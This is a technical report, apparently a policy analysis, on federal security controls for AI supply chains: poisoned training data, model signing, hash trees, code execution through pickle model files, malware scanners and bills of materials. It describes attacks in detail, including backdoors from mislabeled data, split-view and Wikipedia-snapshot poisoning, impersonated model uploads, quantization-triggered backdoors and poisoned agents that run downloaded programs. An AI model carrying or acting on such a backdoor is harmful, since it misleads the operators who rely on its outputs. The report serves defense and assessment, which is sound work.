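NIST changed the project's name that day from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of September 29, 2026, had directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The page now describes a planned overlay for "Predictive SI". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so the January outline still uses "AI". The new name affects how people search for the project but does not change what the controls require.

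### SAFE-AI

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. DoD took the threats in its tables from ATLAS. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) went further in *SAFE-AI* by linking particular threats to particular controls. They published the framework in April 2025, before NIST's concept paper, to fill what they saw as a gap in federal guidance.

The framework divides an AI system into four elements: the environment, the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, it lists controls for the relevant elements and describes the risk that would remain. It also identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and gives assessors questions to ask about them.

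In their column for data, Kressel and colleagues assign SI-4 and SI-10 against data poisoning, along with controls on access, software functions and transmission. They treat a compromised data supplier as a separate threat and assign it SR-1, SR-4 and SR-5, plus staff training. SR-1 covers supply-chain policy, and SR-5 covers purchasing methods. An owner worried about a supplier that delivers poisoned data needs both lists.

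The list for model poisoning contains only SR-3, although the accompanying text recommends access control, continual testing, and baselines for data and model performance. SI-7 appears under a different heading, backdoor and malware insertion, where it applies to both models and data.

Some assignments are also inconsistent. The threat table assigns SR-4 to data, but the master list and the assessor questions apply it only to the platform and the model. The assessor question about a dataset's provenance is under SR-1 instead. Kressel and colleagues call change management critically important for models, yet they assign CM-3 only to the environment and the platform. The 100 controls do not include CM-4 or CM-8.

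The assessor questions are the most practical part of SAFE-AI because they turn a broad control into something an owner has to answer. Under SR-3, an assessor asks how the organization tracks a dataset's chain of custody; under SR-8, what agreements require a supplier to report a compromise; and under SI-4, how the system ensures that nobody poisoned the data before the organization acquired it.

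The sample answer to the SI-4 question is that the system detects earlier poisoning "through [methods]". Here, as throughout the question set, the brackets mark a blank for the organization to fill in. Kressel and colleagues offer more help with a poisoned model. They suggest building a test set with human-checked answers, comparing the model's results with it, and tracing any deviations to their source. Like other accuracy tests, this one would miss a backdoor unless the test set contained the trigger.

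### One poisoned dataset under three guides

Suppose the air force unit buys labeled sensor recordings from a maintenance contractor. Before delivery, someone working for the contractor plants a backdoor by changing the labels on a few hundred recordings. The contractor's managers don't know, and the file arrives exactly as sent.

| Task | DoD | NIST | Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the supplier | SR-6, at design | No guidance yet | SR-5, SR-6 |
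| Record the data's origin | SR-4, at design | SR-4, listed only | SR-4 |
| Look for poisoning before training | SI-4, in development; SI-10 only at deployment | SI-4(2) and SA-15(1), drafted; SI-10 and SI-10(5), listed only | SI-4, SI-10 |
| Detect changes after delivery | SI-7, in development | SI-7, listed only | SI-7 |
| Hear about a problem later | SR-8, in development | No guidance yet | SR-8 |

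Under DoD's tables, the unit would review the contractor, document where the recordings came from and confirm that it had received the genuine file. All of these checks could pass even though the recordings are poisoned. During development, SI-7 would detect changes made after delivery, but this attacker poisoned the recordings before delivery. DoD also wants teams to monitor training to make sure they are using the correct data. That would catch a substituted dataset, but the poisoned recordings are the ones the unit meant to use.

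NIST's candidate SI-10(5) has a similar limit, because the poisoned file satisfies the rule if the unit has approved the contractor as a trusted source. The draft guidance on SA-15(1) is more promising, because the unit could make label quality a condition of deployment. Engineers might, for example, compare a sample of "bearing failed" labels with independent repair records, though they would still have to choose a sample likely to include some of the altered recordings.

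Kressel and colleagues describe this case most directly. They warn that a trusted data source may have been compromised without anyone knowing, which would defeat efforts to buy data securely. They add that the reference data used to validate a dataset may be incomplete or unrepresentative. An authorizing official could use both warnings to describe the residual risk. DoD leaves the official to judge that risk from the evidence in the package, and NIST's proposed format for an overlay entry has no field for residual risk.

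All three guides contain controls that help limit who can supply or change the data, but they help much less with finding poison in data from approved channels.

### Tailor the old controls or write new ones?

NIST's working position is that the existing control catalog can cover most of what AI security requires. Pillitteri and Vassilev said the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". NIST argues that AI security depends heavily on the underlying computer systems, and that many organizations already know how to implement and assess these controls. A separate catalog would duplicate much of that work.

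The argument is strong for attacks that need access. An intruder must get into the storage system to edit training records, and ordinary access restrictions, logs and integrity checks can prevent or expose that. Tailoring can also extend a control to AI components, as the draft guidance for CM-2 does with data pipelines and model settings.

The case for new controls is that tailoring existing ones has left gaps. Kressel and colleagues built SAFE-AI entirely from existing controls, but they contend that current risk frameworks do not comprehensively address AI risks. NIST has left the question open. It asked reviewers of the January outline to identify gaps and invited proposals for controls and enhancements missing from the catalog.

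NIST's format allows an overlay to change a control's requirement, fill in its blanks or add to its explanatory discussion. None of the eleven draft entries changes a requirement. Ten add only discussion, and the other, RA-5, also suggests when to scan for vulnerabilities. Discussion helps system owners who want to follow it, but assessors test a system against the requirement. An owner could read NIST's advice about data pipelines, leave the pipelines out of the baseline configuration, and still argue that the system satisfies CM-2.

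NIST could close much of that gap without writing a new control. For instance, it could reword SI-10 to cover training data explicitly, and DoD could move the control to the development stage. A new control requiring owners to examine acquired datasets for poisoning would be harder to overlook, though. Either way, assessors would need to know what examination is sufficient, and none of the three guides specifies this.

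## What do a hash and a signature prove about a dataset or a model?

Many of the integrity and supply-chain checks in these guides compare a file with an earlier record. The record is usually a hash, and a digital signature shows which key holder approved it. Both work on models and datasets much as they do on ordinary software. Their value depends on when someone made the record and whether the agency has good reason to trust that person.

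### How a publisher signs a model

A model usually consists of several files. Alongside the weights there may be configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing them together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it. The process has six steps:

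1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of each file, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should hold.
4. The publisher releases the signed manifest as a separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
5. The recipient's program checks that the signature came from the expected publisher, using the public key that matches the private one.
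6. It hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if every hash matches.

Altering a model's weights changes their hash. If an attacker edits the manifest to match, the signature becomes invalid, and the attacker can't produce a new one without the private key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model. Deleting its configuration file makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact.

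The signature should cover the whole release. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can alter the settings or the templates that format the model's input without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack, which fails if the publisher signs every file and the recipient checks them all when running the model.

Private keys are a weak point because anyone who steals one can use it to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the publisher proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for models that an insider has signed in its name without permission.

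### Hash trees for large datasets

A manifest becomes unwieldy when a dataset has a billion records. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the hashes alone would take up 32 gigabytes. A single hash of the entire dataset would take up only 32 bytes, but checking one record would then mean reading the whole dataset.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. A program hashes each record, then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this step until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root, so the publisher needs to sign only the root.

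For a billion records, the tree has about 30 levels. To check one record, a recipient needs that record, the signed root and one neighboring hash from each level, or about 960 bytes of hashes. After correcting one label, the publisher recomputes about 30 hashes instead of a billion.

Computers can also calculate the branches in parallel. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) does this on graphics processors, the chips that train most models, and checks models and data as they enter the chips' memory. It was up to 269 times faster than its conventional baseline for models and 180 times faster for datasets. It also attaches a hash to each data item, because developers often mix and shuffle records from several suppliers before training.

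### Checking before the model loads

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters because someone could alter the file in storage.

Hashing can add little time to a model's delivery. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed a 37-minute download of 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, while hashing it in a separate pass afterward added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

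Kliukovkin also designed a verification step for KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers. In its strict mode, the step blocks any model whose signature is missing or wrong. If it let unsigned models through, an attacker who controlled the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. The design was still under review in July 2026.

Even strict verification can accept the wrong model. An attacker could substitute an older version that the publisher signed before fixing a flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The recipient therefore has to specify the model's name and version as well as its signer. Another program with access to the same storage could also change the files after the check.

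### How the steps match the controls

| Step | Control | What the owner must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the files and compare them later | SI-7, SI-7(6) | Whether to list models and datasets among the protected items |
| Repeat the comparison at set times | SI-7(1) | Whether loading a model or starting a training run triggers a check |
| Check software that users install before it runs | SI-7(12) | Whether a downloaded model counts as software |
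| Check the signature before installation | SI-7(15), CM-14 | Whether a model counts as software, and which certificates to approve |
| Confirm that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered | SR-4(3) | Which method to use |
| Detect, keep out and report counterfeits | SR-11 | What counts as a counterfeit model or dataset |

SI-7(6) is the best fit for a training dataset, because SI-7(12), SI-7(15) and CM-14 cover only software or firmware. An owner who wants those three to cover weights should state that in the security plan. An owner starting from the moderate baseline would have to add all four, plus SR-4(3).

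A valid OMS signature may also fail to meet CM-14. Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components* reproduces the control's requirement that the organization recognize and approve the certificate. OMS accepts bare keys and certificates that publishers issue to themselves. Verifying public Sigstore certificates requires access to Sigstore's public services, which is a practical problem on isolated military networks, so Kliukovkin's design uses conventional keys or certificates there.

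SR-4(3) does not prescribe a validation method. The discussion in myctrl.tools' *SR-4(3) Validate As Genuine And Not Altered* mentions hashes and signatures, and suggests monitoring for performance outside the specification as a sign of tampering. Such monitoring may expose a counterfeit chip, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

### Who signs models in 2026?

Several large publishers now sign models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM announced signed Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, although IBM's *Signature verification* still describes signing as experimental. Red Hat signs the Granite models in its own registry. Google's Kaggle is adopting OMS too, according to HiddenLayer,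 a security company that helped develop the standard.

A signature has no effect until someone checks it, and checking is less established than signing. Kliukovkin found that operators still had to set up verification themselves when serving models. The history of other software suggests that voluntary adoption will be slow. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, with three software registries and found that signing increased when a registry required it. An agency could create similar pressure by accepting only signed models.

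A model's signer may not be its developer. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and its catalog includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy identifies it as the one NVIDIA released but gives no independent proof of what happened to the model at Meta.

### When hashes work: expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image datasets that are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Maintainers publish lists instead of the images to avoid storage costs and legal problems, and each user downloads the images separately. The images can change after the maintainer compiles the list. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer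 and the user see different data.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough old domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. The team bought several domains from each dataset's list and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads in six months, which an attacker could have poisoned.

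The researchers then tested the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A domain's owner can replace images but can't edit the published captions, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The resulting model misclassified the target image as intended 60% of the time.

Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer records them before the domain changes owners. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the downloading program discards any image that doesn't match. The new owner can serve a different image, but can't make one with the same hash.

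Only two of the ten datasets originally came with such hashes, and most of the download scripts for those two ignored them. The researchers contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six more datasets. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular downloading program. But three datasets released in 2023, after the researchers first published their findings, had no hashes of the images.

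Exact matching also discards a lot of good data, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. The Conceptual Captions dataset, released in 2018, had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who enforced the hashes would have lost the other 1.8 million. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. An agency can avoid the problem by getting a complete copy of the data, examining it once and hashing that copy.

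Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

### When hashes preserve the poison: Wikipedia snapshots

Their second case concerns datasets that do contain their own text. Developers often train language models on copies of Wikipedia, which its operator released twice a month at the time. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a copy. But the copying process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the released copy would keep the edit even if editors removed it from Wikipedia an hour later.

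The team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. For the other languages it studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers based these estimates on records of how long past corrections had taken, and made no edits themselves. They acknowledged that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

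A hash offers no protection here because the maintainer computes it after the poisoned text is in the snapshot. Everyone who downloads the file can confirm that they have the exact text the maintainer released, including the malicious sentence. A contractor's signature on the mislabeled engine recordings would be valid for the same reason.

Wikipedia could defend against this attack by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. According to the researchers, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. They notified Wikipedia's operator, which acknowledged the weakness, but they do not report a change to the snapshots. Federal buyers could likewise quarantine new data for review before they hash it as approved.

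### Right signature, wrong publisher

Verification also does not protect someone who checks the wrong name. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark.

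Even if OMS had existed then, a signature alone would not have solved the problem. The owners of the misspelled account could have signed their model, and verification would have succeeded for anyone who didn't check the name. IBM's instructions for Granite avoid this by including the expected signer's email address and identity provider in the verification command, so a signature from another account fails.

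Impersonation remains a problem. Ratna Security cites a 2026 InfoWorld report about a malicious model on Hugging Face that was disguised as an OpenAI release and downloaded 244,000 times.

Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong model. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that after an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Software that fetches the model by name would then download the replacement. An agency would notice the change if it had recorded the original model's hash or required the original publisher's signature.

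These checks fit reasonably under SR-11, since a model that falsely carries another developer's name is a counterfeit in the ordinary sense. An owner could use the control to require staff to get a publisher's certificate through a separate, trusted channel. If the model and the certificate come from the same website, an attacker who compromises it can replace both.

### Converted copies

Many users don't run the files that the developer signed. They download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantization changes the file, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature would be equally valid if they had inserted a backdoor first.

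In principle, a recipient could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked 198 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, for the information needed to do this. None recorded all of it, partly because GGUF has no place to describe the computer and software that performed the conversion.

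Better records would help others recreate quantized files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four repositories whose publishers had disclosed most of their inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information, but after working out two missing settings, they recreated seven of eight quantized files exactly.

An agency is safer if it verifies the developer's original weights, quantizes them itself and signs the result with its own key, because it then doesn't have to trust a third party's conversion. This does not protect against a developer who designs weights to behave normally at full precision and misbehave after quantization.

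### Signed records of training

An attestation adds a record of how the model was made. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, which ties a signer to a file's hash, from a provenance claim, which describes the process and inputs that produced the file. A signer can also attest to a property, such as a test score.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for provenance claims about software, and developers can apply the same approach to models. For the engine-failure model, the training system would record the hashes of the sensor recordings, the training code and the finished weights, along with the settings it used and its own identity, and then sign the record.

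The unit could compare the hash in the training record with the hash of the published model. A difference would mean that someone altered the weights between training and release, which a signature made at publication would not detect. If the unit later learned that a dataset was poisoned, it could also search the records for every model trained on that dataset.

Few public models come with even an unsigned version of this information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that the site's metadata listed the training datasets for 7.1% of them and the base model for 29.6%.

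A provenance record is only as reliable as the system and people that produce it:

- **A dishonest developer** can train on one dataset and list another. The signature will be valid, and the weights don't reveal which data produced them.
- **An intruder in the training system** can change the data after the system hashes it, or change the weights before the system hashes them. The developer will then sign a false record without knowing it.
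- **An honest developer** can accurately record the hash of a dataset that someone poisoned earlier.

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is a precedent for the second case in ordinary software. Intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its product, and the company signed the result and sent it to customers, including federal agencies. SLSA's stricter levels reduce this risk by isolating each build and keeping the signing key away from the code that runs in it. A malicious training script then can't forge its own record, but the recipient still has to trust whoever operates the training service.

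CoSAI accepts this dependence on trust. It wants each recipient to decide which signers to believe and to lower its trust in any signer who makes a false claim. This penalizes lying, but only after someone discovers the lie. For ordinary software, an independent party can often rebuild a program and compare the results. Liu and Tsai note that this works for more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Repeating the training of a large model is far more expensive, and small differences in hardware and calculation order can produce different weights even when everyone is honest.

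### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It recommends hashes to protect data in storage and transit, digital signatures to authenticate changes, and a signed, append-only record of the data's origin and changes. The guidance covers both attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. It advises maintainers to publish hashes of the raw data, and users to check datasets before training for malicious or inaccurate material, which a hash cannot detect.

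Industry guidance published a month later covers training in more detail. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin, hashes and any processing applied to it. It also recommends that developers record the proportions in which they mix the sources, since changing them can change the model's behavior. CoSAI advises developers to sign each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and verify it before resuming.

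These measures protect more of the process than signing only the finished model does. For example, an insider who swaps a checkpoint between training stages would cause a mismatch. Both documents are advisory, so they bind a federal system only if its owner or authorizing official makes them requirements.

### The exact meaning of a successful check

If the algorithms are sound and the verification software works correctly, a successful signature check means that the files have not changed since they were signed with a particular key. Evidence about the quality of the data or the safety of the model has to come from elsewhere. An authorization package should describe the result precisely, because "verified model" could suggest that someone has examined the model's behavior. The package should name the files, the key and the time of the check, and explain why the agency believes the key belongs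 to the named publisher.

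## Can loading a model file run an attacker's code, and do malicious-code controls stop it?

Loading some model files runs code, and whoever made the file can choose what that code does. Hashes and signatures don't prevent this, because a malicious publisher can hash and sign a malicious file. But the danger depends heavily on the file format, so an agency can control it more directly than it can control poisoned training data.

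### Why some formats run code

Developers write most machine-learning software in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python runs them one at a time. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three types of instruction that matter for security: those that import a function or other object from a Python library, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object.

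Ordinary models need such instructions. To rebuild a layer of a neural network, for example, the file may import the code that defines the layer and call it with the right settings. But pickle doesn't limit the file to functions related to models. An attacker can make it call a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will run them before the model finishes loading. The commands have the same access to files, passwords and networks as the program that loads the model.

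Warnings about pickle date from at least 2011 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025). Pickle has stayed popular because it can save almost any Python object with little effort. PyTorch, the main framework for building neural networks, puts pickle data inside its own model files, so a file's name may not reveal that it contains pickle.

### What number-only formats leave open

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains weights and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to call functions. The format has undergone independent security audits.

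To run a model, a computer needs its architecture as well as its weights. The architecture specifies what calculations to perform with the weights. It may come from an installed library, a configuration file or Python code that the publisher supplies.

Publisher-supplied code is the most direct route for an attacker. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The code runs only if the user turns on a setting, but it then has the user's full privileges, even if the weights beside it are in safetensors. The team also ran several model-file scanners on these repositories. They reported nothing in the code that can run during loading, as expected of scanners that mainly examine saved models. An owner who wants to use such a model has to review its code as software.

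Attackers can also exploit configuration files. Keras, another framework, describes a model's architecture in JSON, a text format for data, and offers a "safe mode" for loading it. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined this and similar security features and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a malicious model run code of the attacker's choice. They concluded that a file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading. The flaws were in software that rebuilds complete models, so they don't show that safetensors is unsafe. But any program that reads files can have bugs that an attacker could exploit with a malformed file, so the loading library needs security updates like other software.

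Number-only formats don't suit every model either. The engine-failure model might use scikit-learn, a popular library for traditional machine learning. Its usual file formats are all variants of pickle. The developers could export the model to ONNX, an open format limited to a fixed set of operations, but the conversion tools don't support many scikit-learn models. XGBoost, another common choice for this kind of data, can save a model as JSON with no executable code.

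### How many models still use pickle?

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model in no other format. Their count included repositories of any age. Qin and colleagues used a similar threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those 10,023 repositories, 9.3% used pickle.

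The two figures suggest that new models are moving away from pickle while many older ones remain in use. Reputable publishers still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Some repositories offer the same model in both formats, so an agency may only need to choose the safetensors copy.

### What malicious files have done

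In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face (about one in 2,600). Thirty ran programs or scripts that a model has no reason to run, 14 made suspicious outside connections or opened remote access to the computer, and some did both. Nineteen, nearly half, acted only after loading, so a check that stopped once the model had loaded would have missed them.

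Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an outside server control of the computer. Its publisher presented it as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was about 10 kilobytes. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. The researchers kept scanning through August 19 and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, including two that were real-world malware.

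Malicious files are therefore rare, but *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.7 million models in April 2026, so even a low rate could mean hundreds of malicious files.

### How scanners inspect a model file

Ordinary antivirus software checks files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Hugging Face runs one such program, ClamAV, on every upload, along with scanners designed for models.

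A static scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. But the same function can appear in both a legitimate model and an attack. Qin and colleagues checked the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found no malicious behavior in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-detection models, and used a flagged function for the routine step of rebuilding the model. An agency that works with aerial photographs could easily get the same alarms.

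Two newer tools examine how a file uses the functions. DITTO simulates the instructions, then uses a language model to assess whether they look like ordinary rebuilding. Ali and Case's ModelShield loads the model in a controlled environment, runs it on artificial input and monitors its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection.

The table compares the tools on three sets of files. "Detected" is the share of malicious files that a tool flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless files that it flagged.

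| Scanner | 41 malicious files from Hugging Face | PickleBall set (84 malicious, 252 harmless) | DITTO set (92 malicious, 959 harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% detected | 89% detected, 6% false alarms | 92% detected, 5% false alarms |
| PickleScan | 56% detected | 94% detected, 6% false alarms | 100% detected, 29% false alarms |
| Fickling | 80% detected | 2% detected, 100% false alarms | 99% detected, 99.5% false alarms |
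| ModelAudit | 93% detected | 98% detected, 36% false alarms | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 100% detected | 56% detected, no false alarms | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 100% detected, 0.7% false alarms |

The first two columns of percentages come from Ali and Case, and the last comes from Qin and colleagues. ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 files means little, because Ali and Case used ModelShield to find those files. The last column excludes files that a tool failed to scan, which for ModelScan were about a fifth of the set.

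PickleScan detected between 56% and 100% of malicious files, depending on the set, which is a reason to distrust any single score. ModelShield scored 56%, but 23 of the 37 files it missed ran without doing any harm, and most of those only printed a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. An attack that depends on conditions absent from the test machine would go undetected in the same way.

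False alarms are a bigger problem in practice because almost all models are harmless. Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and the tools together flagged 565. Only eight of those were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each malicious model. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

Researchers have also shown that attackers can evade scanners. Ali and Case tried 29 published examples on four static scanners and ModelShield, and only ModelShield detected all 29.

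### Which controls apply?

SI-3, the control on malicious code protection, fits this threat most closely. The text that FedRAMP reproduces requires scans of files from external sources as users download, open or execute them. It lets the organization choose signature-based protection, non-signature-based protection or both. An owner could therefore meet SI-3 with ordinary antivirus software that has little ability to detect malicious code in pickle files, unless the security plan names a model scanner.

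SI-3 also requires the organization to address false positives. NIST gives relevant advice under SA-11(1), a control on code analysis by developers. It says that a large number of ignored findings may point to a problem with the tool or process, and that the organization should weigh the results against other evidence.

Two SI-3 enhancements would help, although neither is in a NIST baseline. SI-3(6) calls for testing the protection with known harmless code. A suitable test would be a pickle file that tries to call a forbidden function but does no damage. SI-3(8) calls for detecting unauthorized operating-system commands, which overlaps with what ModelShield monitors. Owners should also apply SI-3 earlier than DoD's tables do, because engineers may load a downloaded model during development, months before deployment.

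SC-18 covers mobile code. NIST's definition, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-18 Mappings*, includes any program or content that can cross a network and run on a remote system. A pickle file fits that definition, but NIST's examples are mostly web technologies such as JavaScript, so an owner may not think to treat models as mobile code.

SC-18 requires the organization to define which mobile code is acceptable and to control its use. An owner could use it to prohibit pickle files and publisher-supplied loading code. A less strict policy could accept them only with a trusted source's digital signature, which NIST's discussion mentions as an option. myctrl.tools' *SC-18 Mobile Code* lists the control at DoD impact levels 4, 5 and 6 with no specific DoD requirements, so the owner decides how to treat models.

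CM-7 limits a system to the functions and software it needs, and CM-7(5) allows only approved programs to run. A list of approved programs would not stop a malicious pickle file on its own, because the list has to include Python for the model to work, and the attacker's instructions run inside Python. The system's owner would need to extend the list to cover file formats and loading code.

SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each running process, which commercial operating systems already provide. This stops one program from altering another's code, but a malicious model runs inside the program that loaded it and can use everything that program can reach. NIST names sandboxing and virtualization as stronger ways to isolate software. SC-44 fits better because it covers detonation chambers, which are isolated environments for opening suspicious files. Whichever control the owner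 cites, the loading environment should have no outside network connection, no passwords and no mission data.

### Scan, ban or convert?

A ban on unsafe formats gives an assessor firmer evidence than a clean scan, which means only that one version of one tool recognized nothing dangerous. With a ban, the assessor can check the format of every model file, then try to load a harmless pickle file and confirm that the system refuses it. The result doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before. The format check has to examine each file's contents because file names are unreliable. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of 1,266 files with names that suggested pickle and no valid scan result did not need pickle.

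Banning pickle would rule out models that exist only in that format. A restricted loader is a compromise. PyTorch's version, on by default since release 2.6, lets pickle call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn off this restriction to keep their models working, so an assessor would have to check the setting. The team also built its own loader, PickleBall, which tailors the list of approved functions to each library. In the team's tests, it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

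The agency can also convert a model it needs. Engineers load the pickle file once in an isolated environment, with a restricted loader if possible, and save the weights as safetensors. They then discard the environment and move only the new file to the operational system. Malicious code may still run during the conversion, so the evidence depends on how well the environment was isolated. As with a quantized copy, the agency then has to sign the new file itself.

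SI-3 requires scanning in every baseline, so a system with a format rule still needs it. The format rule also does not cover publisher-supplied code or flaws in the loading library. An assessor should confirm that the system blocks unapproved loading code and that the library is up to date.

### A backdoor in the weights contains no code

All these controls look for executable instructions or limit what those instructions can do, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers.

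Suppose the mislabeled sensor recordings produce an engine model that fails to detect a failing bearing whenever the trigger is present. If the unit saves that model in safetensors, a static scanner will find no function calls to list. When run in an isolated environment, the model will start no programs and open no connections. It will return a prediction like any other engine model, and a malicious-code scanner cannot determine whether that prediction is correct.

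NIST's discussion of SI-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SI-3*, lists backdoors among the attacks that malicious code can include. Here "backdoors" means hidden functions in software, but the term is also used for poisoned models, so an assessor could mistakenly think SI-3 covers them.

Agents are a partial exception because they act on a model's output. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned agents that issued a command to download and run a program. A system with SI-3(8) might have caught that command as it ran, though a scan of the weights beforehand would have found nothing.

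## What can a bill of materials for an AI system show?

An agency depends on written records to learn which data and earlier models shaped a model's weights, because scanning the model file for malicious code does not show this. A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets, with details of how the developer made them. Both are structured files that a program can search, so an agency with hundreds of systems could find every one built on a particular model if the entries are present and correct.

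### What an ML-BOM adds

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for an SBOM to list each component's name, version, producer, license, hash and at least one identifier, plus the other components it depends on. The SBOM's author should mark any missing information as unknown or withheld. The guidance applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields.

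CISA's minimum also lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A supplier could argue that weights and training images fall into that category. Its SBOM might then list every Python library in the product, omit the model, and still meet the minimum.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA takes part, published a list of additional bill-of-materials elements for AI. The list has 13 elements for each model, including its producer, version, hash, license, architecture and training methods, and ten for each dataset, including its hash, license and sensitivity. The dataset's provenance entry covers who supplied the data and how it was collected, cleaned and labeled.

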